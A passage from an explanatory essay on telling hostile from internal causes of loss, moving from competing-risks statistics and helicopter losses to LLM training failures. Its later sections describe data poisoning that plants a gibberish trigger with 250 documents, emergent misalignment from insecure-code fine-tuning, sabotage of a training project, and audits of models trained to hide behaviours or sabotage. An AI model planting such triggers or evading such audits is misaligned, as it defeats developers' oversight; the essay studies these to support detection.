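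Critics can object that the shares depend on how finely someone lists the causes. The original crash had two necessary causes, jamming and one defect. If a reviewer divides the defect into a programmer's mistake and a test that failed to catch it, there are three necessary causes, and the jamming's share drops from half to a third. If the software supplier's lawyer instead divides the attack into buying the jammer, choosing the place and switching it on, the attack's share rises to three quarters. The crash is the same in each case, so people with money at stake have a reason to argue for the list that favors them.

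One reply is to settle the list of causes before any loss occurs, for example by allowing one entry for each protective system that failed. Another is to divide the loss first between hostile and internal causes, and then within each group. The hostile group gets a half however many steps the attack had, and two necessary internal weaknesses get a quarter each. But the hostile share is a half only because there are two groups, so it is the same for the drone with the badly packed parachute as for the one without a parachute. Both methods make the shares consistent between record-keepers, but the shares still don't measure how much each cause contributed.

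The choice of rule can change the totals considerably. Suppose a company loses ten drones: four to internal faults alone, three to attacks alone, and three to an attack and one latent weakness. If the insurers dispute all three mixed losses, the rules give these totals:

| Rule | Hostile | Internal | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cause, counting dormant faults | 3 | 7 | Statistics |
| First cause, counting only events | 6 | 4 | Statistics |
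| Proximate cause, if the attack prevails | 6 | 4 | Payment |
| 50/50 clause, before arbitration | 4.5 | 5.5 | Payment |
| Shapley division | 4.5 | 5.5 | Statistics |
| Every contributing cause in full | 6 | 7 | Prevention |

The last row adds up to 13 because it includes each mixed loss twice. It shows how many losses the company could have prevented by stopping every attack (six) or by eliminating every internal fault (seven).

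A company that stores every contributing cause and the order of events can calculate any of these totals later. If it stores only the proximate cause, it can't tell which of the six hostile losses a repair would have prevented. Two cause fields, like those NERC uses for power lines, are enough for the drone with the defective backup, but would leave out one cause if the parachute had also failed.

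## How sorted losses become rates

The same ten drone crashes can include three hostile losses or six, depending on the rule for mixed losses. Once an organisation chooses a rule, it can divide each count by exposure to get a rate. But hostile and internal causes are competing risks, since each removes systems that the other might have destroyed later. Statisticians therefore measure both how fast each cause removes systems from service and what share of the systems it has removed by a given time.

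### Hazard and cumulative incidence

The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which systems still in service fail from one particular cause. If T is the time of the loss, the hazard for cause k is:

h_k(t) = limit, as Δt shrinks to zero, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δt, cause = k | T ≥ t) / Δt

The hazard from cause k at time t is the fraction of systems surviving to t that cause k destroys in the next short interval, divided by the length of the interval. *Competing risks and the clinical community*, a paper for medical researchers, compares these hazards to forces that pull a patient out of the initial state.

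The cumulative incidence is the probability that cause k has destroyed a system by time t:

F_k(t) = P(T ≤ t, cause = k) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h_k(u) du

Here S(u) is the probability that the system is still in service at time u, with all causes acting on it. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* distinguishes the hazard, which measures rates, from the cumulative incidence, which measures risks.

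Suppose a fleet flies H hours and loses n_k aircraft to cause k, which has a constant hazard λ_k. The logarithm of the probability of this record depends on λ_k through the terms n_k ln λ_k − λ_k H. Their slope with respect to λ_k is n_k/λ_k − H, which is zero when λ_k = n_k/H. The record is therefore most probable when the rate equals the number of losses to that cause divided by the exposure. Losses to other causes affect this estimate only by ending some aircraft's flying hours early.

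The invented delivery company had 1.0 internal and 1.4 hostile losses per 10,000 flight hours in its second year. At those rates, a new drone has a 41 per cent chance of being lost to an attacker within 5,000 hours and a 29 per cent chance of being lost to an internal failure. If engineers cut the internal rate by 90 per cent and the hostile rate stays the same, the chance of being lost to an attacker rises to 49 per cent, because more drones survive long enough for attackers to hit them.

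### American helicopters from 2001 to 2009

Couch and Lindell counted 375 American military helicopter losses between October 2001 and September 2009, during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A loss in their study could be a destroyed aircraft or an event that killed someone aboard, so some of the helicopters survived. They sorted the losses into three categories:

- Combat hostile action covers losses that resulted directly from weapons fired at the aircraft. It includes helicopters that crashed while evading a threat, that troops later destroyed on the ground, or that the services judged beyond repair.
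- Combat non-hostile covers Class A mishaps in a recognised combat theatre that did not result directly from an enemy weapon.
- Non-combat covers Class A mishaps everywhere else.

The Joint Aircraft Survivability Program Office (2010) published a version of the study in its newsletter that more loosely defined a loss as hostile if hostile fire "was involved". If a bullet slightly damaged a helicopter and the pilot then landed it badly, the loss would be hostile under this definition, while the stricter one would require someone to decide whether the bullet was the direct cause. Both versions give the same counts, so the looser wording may just be a summary of the stricter definition.

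| Category | Losses | Flight hours | Losses per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 70 | 3,026,483 | 2.31 |
| Accidents in combat theatres | 157 | 3,026,483 | 5.19 |
| Accidents elsewhere | 148 | 8,176,645 | 1.81 |

Hostile action caused 19 per cent of all losses but 31 per cent of those in the combat theatres. The lower percentage is calculated from a total that includes 148 accidents in places without enemy fire. The 19 per cent figure is the right one for budgeting replacements across the whole fleet, while a commander in Iraq would need the 31 per cent figure.

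Rates can mislead in the same way if their denominators differ. Couch and Lindell divided all accidents by total flight hours but hostile losses only by hours in theatre, so they reported an accident rate of about 2.7 per 100,000 hours, slightly above the hostile rate of 2.31. When both are divided by the same hours, accidents were more than twice as frequent as hostile losses in theatre and more than four times as frequent over all 11.2 million flight hours.

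The counts are also small enough for chance to affect the rates. With 70 losses, random variation alone means the underlying hostile rate could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.9 per 100,000 hours. In fiscal years 2005 and 2007, the services had 10 to 15 more accidents outside the theatres than in earlier years. Couch and Lindell found that neither of the resulting jumps in the overall accident rate was statistically significant.

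The fall in the rate of hostile losses since Vietnam is far too large to be due to chance. American forces lost 2,066 helicopters to hostile action there, or 16.26 per 100,000 hours, seven times the later rate. Even this comparison depends on which types of helicopter flew. Attack and observation helicopters had about twice the hostile loss rate of cargo and utility helicopters in Vietnam, and they flew 23 per cent of the hours there but 43 per cent in the later wars. If they had flown 43 per cent of the hours in Vietnam too, the rate there would have been about 18.8, or eight times the later rate.

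### Did the enemy also cause accidents?

The accident rate was 2.9 times as high inside the theatres as outside. The rates would have been about the same if the enemy's presence had not affected accidents and flying conditions had otherwise been alike. At the outside rate, the helicopters in theatre would have had about 55 accidents instead of 157. This estimate uses the published counts and hours, but Couch and Lindell do not calculate it. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, since the ratio is still between about 2.3 and 3.6 after allowing for random variation.

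Not all 102 can be blamed on the enemy. Especially early in the Iraq war, helicopters often landed on unprepared ground, where the rotors threw up so much dust that the pilot could not see. These accidents became rarer as crews gained experience, even though the war continued. The helicopters also carried more passengers and flew more intensively, and their crews took more risks on many missions.

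Dust cannot be the whole explanation either, because human error, the category that includes dust accidents, made up almost the same share of accidents in theatre (79 per cent) as elsewhere (77 per cent). The remaining accidents, mostly mechanical failures, were therefore also about 2.6 times as frequent per flight hour in theatre. The ground may explain part of this. In six of the twelve engine failures in theatre, investigators cited conditions, such as uneven terrain and thin air, that had made the damage or injuries worse. Over flat ground at sea level, the same failure might have ended in a safe landing.

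Night flying links the two kinds of loss more directly. Three quarters of the hostile losses happened in daylight or twilight, when gunners could see their targets, so flying at night offered some protection. But 60 per cent of the accidents in theatre happened at night, compared with 38 per cent elsewhere. Crews in theatre flew a larger share of their hours in darkness and accepted more risk when they did. Moving a mission from day to night may therefore protect a helicopter from missiles but make it more likely to hit a power line. Couch and Lindell did not publish separate day and night hours, so we can't calculate from their paper how many more accidents happened because crews flew at night to avoid enemy fire.

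### Why first causes cannot settle the question

More detailed records of the same kind would not solve this problem. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, imagined that each individual has a potential survival time for every cause of death, which is the age at which that cause would kill it if no other cause existed. Researchers observe only the shortest of these times and the corresponding cause. Two causes are independent if knowing one potential time gives no information about the other.

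Tsiatis proved that for any record of first causes, however large, there is a set of independent potential times that would produce exactly the same record. A model that assumes independence will therefore fit perfectly even if the true potential times are strongly dependent. He pointed out that researchers often took a good fit as support for independence, which it does not provide.

His example shows how large the error can be. He chose two dependent causes and calculated what a researcher would conclude by assuming they were independent. The true probability of surviving the first cause alone to age five, in arbitrary units, is 61 per cent. The researcher would get 17 per cent, even with perfect data and no mistakes in the calculation.

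Suppose a company starts the year with 100 drones, and attackers bring down 30 while another 20 fail by themselves. Without the attacks, 20 would have failed if the attackers hit only drones that would have lasted the year, or 50 if every drone they hit was about to fail anyway. The company's loss record is the same in both cases. Assuming that attacks and internal failures are independent and occur at steady rates gives 24, but the record contains no evidence for this number over the others.

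Peterson (1976) derived the general limits in *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions*. These limits, which are 20 and 50 here, are often too wide to be very useful.

Removing one cause can therefore change the rate of the other, and a prominent example comes from medicine. According to *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer*, the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while deaths from heart disease fell sharply. If people at high risk of heart disease are also at high risk of cancer, preventing deaths from heart disease leaves more people alive who are likely to get cancer. The flat cancer rate could then hide some progress in treating cancer.

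For machines, the accident rate "without the enemy" also depends on what prevents the hostile losses, so there is no single rate until that is specified. A ceasefire would let helicopter crews fly higher and by day, which should reduce accidents. Armour would prevent some hostile losses, but its weight would strain the engine more and could increase accidents.

### Extra information and its limits

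Researchers can narrow the range if they know of a background variable that affects one cause but not the other. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which such variables overcome Tsiatis's result in two common types of model. But these conditions are assumptions, and Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) write in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* that no restriction that makes the results more informative can be tested.

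Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, shows that this is too pessimistic for some restrictions. His method needs one variable that affects only the first cause and another that affects only the second. Suppose that battery age affects only a drone's internal failures and that its district affects only attacks. After a year, these shares of the drones are still flying:

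| | Safe district | Dangerous district |
|---|---|---|
| New battery | 90% | 72% |
| Old battery | 80% | ? |

If the causes are also independent, moving to a dangerous district multiplies survival by 0.8 for both kinds of battery, so the missing share should be 64 per cent. If the company finds 70 per cent instead, and has enough drones to rule out chance, at least one of its assumptions is false.

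Akhmedov uses tables like this to estimate how strongly the causes depend on each other, so he does not need to assume they are independent. He does have to choose a family of formulas for that dependence beforehand. He then checks whether the recorded causes fit the result. A poor fit shows that at least one assumption is wrong but not which one, and a good fit doesn't prove the assumptions. For drones or helicopters, the method's weak point would be its need for a variable that affects only one cause, since dangerous districts may also be dusty.

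### Losses with no known cause

So far every loss has had a known cause. Now suppose a record lists 100 losses, of which 20 are coded hostile, 60 internal and 20 unknown. The hostile share then lies between 20 and 40 per cent, depending on how many of the unknown losses were attacks.

Many analysts divide the unknown losses in the same proportion as the known ones. A quarter of the 80 known losses were hostile, so they count five of the 20 unknown losses as hostile and get a hostile share of 25 per cent. This is correct only if investigators are equally good at identifying attacks and internal failures. The table shows other mixes of attacks and internal failures that could have produced the same record.

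| Attacks among the 20 unknown losses | Hostile share of all losses | Attacks identified | Internal losses identified | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 75% | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 10 | 30% | 67% | 86% | 3 |
| 15 | 35% | 57% | 92% | 9 |
| 20 | 40% | 50% | 100% | No upper limit |

Attacks may well be harder to identify than internal failures. A skilled intruder erases traces, and an aircraft shot down by the enemy often lies where investigators cannot reach it. If so, proportional allocation understates the hostile share. It overstates that share if attacks are easier to identify, for example because a missile leaves fragments in the wreckage while a brief software fault leaves nothing.

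The last column compares the odds of an attack among the unknown losses with the odds among the known ones. Bakoyannis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis*, use this ratio to study HIV patients in East Africa who disappeared from care. Some had left the programme and others had died without the clinic knowing. Health workers traced some patients, but those they could not find may have been more likely to be dead than those they found. Nobody can estimate the ratio from the data, so Bakoyannis and colleagues repeat the analysis for many values and report how far it can move from one before a finding loses statistical significance.

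The same approach works for a claim such as "fewer than a third of our losses are hostile". In the example, this holds as long as the odds ratio is below six. A manager who doesn't know the exact ratio may still be able to judge whether six is plausible. With only 100 losses, she should also allow for chance, as Bakoyannis and colleagues do in their calculations.

### Estimating rates from partly known causes

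Investigators can often rule out some causes without identifying the one responsible. Usher and Hodgson (1988), in *Maximum likelihood analysis of component reliability using masked system life-test data*, developed a way to use this partial information. They considered a three-component system that fails as soon as any component does, and looked for the failure rates that make the observed data most probable.

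Lin, Usher and Guess (1993), in *Exact Maximum Likelihood Estimation Using Masked System Data*, illustrate the method with 30 simulated failures over a total running time of 10.13 units. The cause was known in 20 cases, of which six were failures of component 1, six of component 2 and eight of component 3. Of the other ten, three came from component 1 or 2, one from 1 or 3, three from 2 or 3, and three could have come from any of the components.

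One way to estimate the rates is to share out the masked failures, whose exact cause is unknown, in proportion to each component's known failures. Components 1 and 2 have six known failures each, so each gets half of the three masked failures that could belong to either. Sharing out all ten masked failures gives totals of about 8.8, 9.7 and 11.5. The analyst then shares them out again in proportion to the new totals, and repeats this until the totals settle at about 8.7, 10.0 and 11.3. Dividing by the running time gives rates of 0.86, 0.99 and 1.11. The true rate in the simulation was 1 for every component, and Lin and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is probably at least 20 per cent.

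The components could just as well be hostile, internal and natural causes of loss. If every masked loss could have had any of the causes, the method reduces to proportional allocation, and for the 100 losses it gives the same 25 per cent. It therefore needs the same assumption, which *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) writes out in symbols:

P(masked | cause r₁, time t) = P(masked | cause r₂, time s), for all causes r₁ and r₂ and all times t and s

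The probability that a cause stays masked must not depend on the cause or on when the loss happened. This may be reasonable for three parts on the same circuit board, but it is much harder to accept when one of the causes is a person trying to avoid detection. Lin and colleagues also assume that the components fail independently and at constant rates, and that the researcher watches every system until it fails. Most helicopters survive a war, so an analyst would need an extended version of the method that allows for survivors.

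Later researchers let the probability of masking depend on the cause, as *Reliability of components of coherent systems* (2017) describes, but they need outside information to estimate it. In *Bayes Estimation of Component-Reliability from Masked System-Life Data*, Lin, Usher and Guess (1996) add engineers' prior knowledge of how reliable each component is. This suits hard drives better than attacks, because less is known in advance about attacks.

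A more convincing remedy is to reinvestigate some of the masked losses. *Estimating component-defect probability from masked system success/failure data* proposes a two-stage procedure in which engineers examine a sample of them intensively. If an analyst picked ten of the 20 unknown losses at random and found six attacks, she would estimate 12 attacks among the 20 and a hostile share of 32 per cent. The sample must be random, and investigators must be able to solve the cases in it. If they examine only the wrecks they can reach, the same problem arises as with the untraced patients.

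### Forecasting when attackers choose

An analyst might forecast losses by multiplying the rates by next year's planned flight hours. If American helicopters had flown another million hours in the same theatres, this method would have predicted about 52 accidents and 23 hostile losses. The accident forecast assumes that crews, machines and conditions stay much the same. The hostile-loss forecast also assumes that the enemy will keep attacking in the same way.

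The change in weapons since Vietnam shows how unreliable that assumption is. According to Couch and Lindell, small arms and automatic weapons caused 94 per cent of hostile helicopter losses in Vietnam but only 31 per cent in Afghanistan and Iraq. Multiplying these shares by the total loss rates shows that losses to small arms and automatic weapons fell from about 15.3 to 0.7 per 100,000 hours, while losses to all other weapons, mainly shoulder-launched missiles and rockets, rose from about 1.0 to 1.6. A planner with only the Vietnam figures would have overestimated the later danger from guns and underestimated the danger from missiles.

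Much of the fall came from better helicopters. After Vietnam, the Army required its new utility helicopter to fly safely for at least 30 minutes after a rifle-calibre bullet hit it anywhere. Losses to other weapons rose, but portable missiles had also become more common, so the rise doesn't prove that enemies had studied these improvements. Still, an enemy who finds that rifles no longer work has good reason to look for another weapon. Stephen Mundt argues in the Joint Aircraft Survivability Program Office's newsletter that helicopters must be able to survive a hit partly because an enemy may bring a new weapon or tactic.

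Radar-guided weapons destroyed no American helicopters in Iraq or Afghanistan. If a gearbox had caused no losses in three million hours, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident that its loss rate was below about 0.1 per 100,000 hours under similar conditions. The same calculation for radar-guided weapons is of little use in predicting losses in a future war, because few enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan had them. Couch and Lindell warn designers not to dismiss the threat. They are similarly cautious about the low losses of tactical jets in those wars, because the jets faced much weaker air defences than in Vietnam.

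A forecaster can do better by splitting the hostile rate into the number of attacks per flight hour and the probability that an attack succeeds. Engineers can estimate the probability of success from tests against known weapons, but the number of attacks depends on the attackers' choices.

Suppose attackers target a company's delivery drones 40 times a year, always on its northern route, where 30 per cent of attacks succeed, so the company loses 12 drones a year. It then installs better navigation on that route, which cuts the success rate there to 5 per cent, and forecasts two losses for the following year. But attacks on its southern route succeed 20 per cent of the time. If the attackers move there and attack as often as before, the company will lose eight drones, so the new equipment will have saved four drones instead of ten.

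## Failures that arise while an AI model is trained

A large language model is a program that generates text using billions of numbers called weights. Developers train it by feeding it huge amounts of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce its prediction error. A training run can stop early, or finish but leave the model with a defect. The methods used to find the causes of aircraft and power line failures also work well for stopped runs. The cause of a defect is much harder to identify, because nothing visibly breaks.

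### Training runs that stop

Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) share the work of training and advance in step, so one broken processor can stop them all. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware failures caused 78 per cent of the 419. GPU faults accounted for 30.1 per cent and GPU memory faults for another 17.2 per cent.

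Over about 21 million GPU-hours of exposure, the rate was about 20 unexpected interruptions per million GPU-hours. Competing risks matter less here than for helicopters because an interrupted run restarts from its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and any cause can then interrupt it again.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The figure for Llama 3 was about 3.8, if the servers in both runs held eight GPUs each. Memory faults rose from 17.2 per cent of interruptions in the Llama 3 run to 22.9 per cent in the later one, and became the most common cause, because other faults had become rarer. The rate of memory faults went from about 0.65 to 0.53 per 1,000 servers per day, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

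These rates are a poor guide to larger clusters. Llama 3's rate implies a failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, and the later job's rate implies one every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the actual figure at 18 minutes. A cluster of that size spans several buildings, so the extra network equipment may explain part of the gap.

### Logs with no code for sabotage

Meta sorted the later job's 678 interruptions into 16 cause codes:

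| Cause code | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Attached devices (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeout | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% |
| System reboot | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |
| Eight other codes | 160 | 23.6% |

Only 1 per cent of the causes are marked unknown, but "communication timeout" and "system reboot" describe what happened rather than why. If nobody knew the reason for those either, the masked share was about 16 per cent.

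None of the 16 codes covers hostile causes. An engineer who found sabotage would presumably have to record it as a software bug.

The Chinese company ByteDance has published a larger log, which has the same gap. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, list about 55,000 incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months, sorted by symptom. For three symptoms in its largest jobs, the company also looked for the root cause:

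| Symptom | Infrastructure | User code |
|---|---|---|
| Job hangs | 21 | 5 |
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 |
| Invalid numbers in the results | 3 | 1 |

The same symptom can therefore have quite different causes, but engineers often have a good reason not to look for them. Thousands of GPUs stand idle during an investigation, so ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines and restarts the job. Meta's diagnostic tool is also designed to locate failures, not to detect tampering. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately introduced failures, it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time.

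*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers a cluster of 504 GPUs, includes only failures that the GPU driver reports through error codes. Someone who altered the training program would usually not trigger one.

Sabotage can cause failures in training. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a training project. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the interference had affected a research project but not its commercial projects or large models. According to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, and a court of first instance treated the matter as a breach of contract and awarded it 500,000.

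The former intern says he stopped another intern's programs about five times in some ten days, and denies poisoning anything. Former colleagues allege that he interfered with several projects for nearly five months and disguised it as hardware trouble. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that their account comes from one side and that an appeal is still undecided. If the colleagues are right, engineers spent months looking for random faults that were really attacks, and a log from that period would overstate internal causes. On the former intern's account, about five entries in the log would be wrong.

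### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips produce wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that the effects range from harmless noise to sudden jumps in the prediction error and lasting changes to the weights.

According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent data corruption, or one every nine days, and Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Both companies could count only the events they noticed. The cause is often a chip with a latent weakness that passed the manufacturer's tests and fails only under the heavy load of training.

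The source of a wrong number is hard to find because the GPUs combine their results at every step. As Wan and colleagues explain, one machine's error then affects the update that all the others receive. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers identified the server responsible for that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

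Meta also built a test in which servers repeat the same short piece of training under conditions that should give identical results. If one server's checkpoint differs from the rest, its hardware is probably faulty. If every server produces the same bad result, the code or the data is more likely to be at fault. The test can't show whether someone added bad code on purpose, and a saboteur who altered the software on a single server could make the problem look like a broken chip.

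Meta traced all 37 interruptions in its category for numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers. Treating them as 37 independent events would make the estimated rate look more certain than it is, because a bad server can interrupt a run repeatedly until someone finds it.

Silent data corruption doesn't always stop a training run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the prediction error can stay much the same while the weights drift from the values they would otherwise have reached. The finished model then differs from the one the developers meant to train, but they have no interruption to log.

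### Defects in finished models

Training data and rewards can also cause a defect that nobody notices until much later. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, but the habit became obvious only over several generations. OpenAI traced it to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which it had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors.

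The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that one ChatGPT personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the other modes did. This disparity led investigators to a reward used in one part of the training. But an employee could have set the same reward to plant the habit deliberately, so the pattern could not show that the cause was internal.

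In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

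The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

Random sampling would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents. The largest model was trained on about 155 million documents, assuming the ordinary ones were as long on average as the poisoned ones. An auditor who read 100,000 of them at random would have a 15 per cent chance of coming across a poisoned document, and would still have to recognise it.

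It is less clear how much danger this poses to commercial models. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues say more complex ones might need more data. They did not test whether the gibberish behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The largest model they tested was also small by 2026 standards.

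A similar hidden behaviour can arise by accident. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. The model refused harmful requests, but answered about 7 per cent of them when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Ordinary safety tests missed this because they rarely include such instructions.

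The fault came from a late stage of training in which the model learns from 378,341 pairs of answers. Other language models had written the answers, and an automated grader had marked one in each pair as better. In some pairs, the grader had ranked an answer that complied with a harmful request above one that refused. The result resembled a planted trigger, although nobody had planted these pairs.

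### The same data, by mistake or on purpose

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned several models on computer code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on bad medical advice can have the same effect.

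Training on secure code did not cause the problem, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. The purpose expressed in the text therefore affected the result, but that purpose may differ from the purpose of the person who supplied the text. A careless contractor and a saboteur could both deliver the same insecure code without comment, and a developer who trained on it would get the same kind of model.

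In terms of Bayes's rule, once the investigator knows the data, the finished model adds nothing about intent:

P(model | data, sabotage) = P(model | data, mistake)

These two probabilities are equal, so the odds of sabotage don't change. This assumes that the supplier influenced the model only through the data. The data themselves can still be informative. Hundreds of documents that follow one odd phrase with gibberish are unlikely to be an accident, whereas flawed code is common on the internet. OLMo 2 shows why a trigger alone is not enough to infer sabotage.

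Part of the cause may also predate the fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that grow stronger when a model becomes misaligned. Artificially strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

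Whoever wrote those stories presumably did not mean to influence a language model. If a saboteur later supplied the insecure code, the result would be a mixed loss, combining an innocent weakness from the first stage of training with a hostile act in the second. However, the search is weaker evidence than training a model without the stories would be.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the training examples that cause the most misalignment differ from model to model. A supplier could therefore test a data set on one model, find nothing wrong, and deliver it in good faith to a developer whose model it damages.

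### Looking for a planted behaviour

Investigators have to find a defect before they can trace its cause. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated investigator finds defects. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. The investigator, a language model, questioned each of these models in 16 separate runs and could make ten guesses at the end of each run.

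The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with its best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Access to the target's internal activity helped with some models, but less than the best tools that worked without it. The test was generous in allowing ten guesses, although a stronger investigator might have done better.

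Other results look more encouraging. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined five models. Together they identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and wrongly flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

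None of this shows where a behaviour came from. AuditBench trained each of its 14 behaviours into four models, using different combinations of training methods. An investigator who correctly reported a secret loyalty still did not know which combination had produced it. The training method also affected how likely an investigation was to succeed. The best tool worked in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less with models that had learned from examples of it. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nobody planted anything.

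### Tracing a behaviour to its data

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two main ways to connect a behaviour to training data. Researchers can search the data for text that the model repeats almost word for word, or estimate from the training calculations how much each example influenced the behaviour. Searching for repeated text would not find the cause of emergent misalignment, because the toxic answers don't appear in the insecure code.

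Xiao and Aranguri used a cheaper alternative for OLMo 2. They ran the new, harmful answers and the old refusals through the model as it was before the late training stage, and recorded the average internal activity for each. The difference is a list of numbers, b, that describes how the behaviour changed. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, which gave a second list, d. The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two:

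score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

A score near 1 means the pair pushed the model in the direction it changed, and a negative score means the pair pushed it the other way. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a method based on the training calculations and $500 for one in which a language model judged the pairs.

They then tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating the late stage of training. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent, and swapping the labels in those pairs reduced them by 78 per cent. Engineers would like to apply this kind of counterfactual test to a crashed drone. It is possible here because a developer can train a model twice. The results show that those pairs together caused much of the behaviour, but not that each of them contributed.

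The ranking would have been the same if an attacker had written the pairs. The evidence that the contamination was accidental comes from what is known about how the developers generated the data. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because it was the only recent, competitive open model family that came with its late-stage training data and intermediate checkpoints. An outsider could not repeat the test on most commercial models.

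An attacker might also interfere with the tracing. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes that researchers rarely consider participants who manipulate attribution scores while still supplying useful data. A method that works well on accidental contamination may therefore fail against an attacker who knows it is in use.

### The records an investigator would need

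Developers have to decide which training records to keep before they know anything is wrong. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that training already calculates each example's effect on the weights and then discards it. Reconstructing these effects after training takes one or two more passes through all the training data, which developers can avoid by saving a compressed version during training.

| Record | What it could establish |
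|---|---|
| Origin of each data item | Who supplied it, when, and by what process |
| Changes to data, code and rewards | Which account altered what, and when |
| Checkpoints | When a behaviour first appeared, and a point from which to retrain |
| Assignment of servers to parts of the model | Whether one machine's hardware could explain an error |

Saved checkpoints can help an investigator quickly find when a behaviour arose during training. If the developer has kept 1,000 checkpoints and the behaviour persists once it appears, she can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. After about ten tests, she will have narrowed the change to the interval between two consecutive checkpoints, and can look up the data and code changes made in that interval. This method fails if she doesn't know the phrase that triggers the behaviour, or if a later stage of training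 activates something the model learned much earlier.

Access logs have to be on a system that people with access to the training machines can't edit. Otherwise a saboteur could delete his own entries, and an innocent colleague whose account he had used would become the suspect. Even an intact log shows only which account did what, so the record-keeper would also need evidence of motive, such as messages, a pattern of concealment or a confession, to enter a hostile cause. If the developer knows which examples caused a defect but not who supplied them or why, the record-keeper should code the cause as "masked", because it could still be hostile or internal.

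## How to tell an attack on a deployed AI system from its own error

A model can also fail after deployment. Failures can be worse with agents, AI systems that run commands and operate other programs, because an agent can destroy data as well as give a wrong answer. When an agent fails, an attacker may have manipulated it, or it may have made the error on its own.

### Two coding assistants in July 2025

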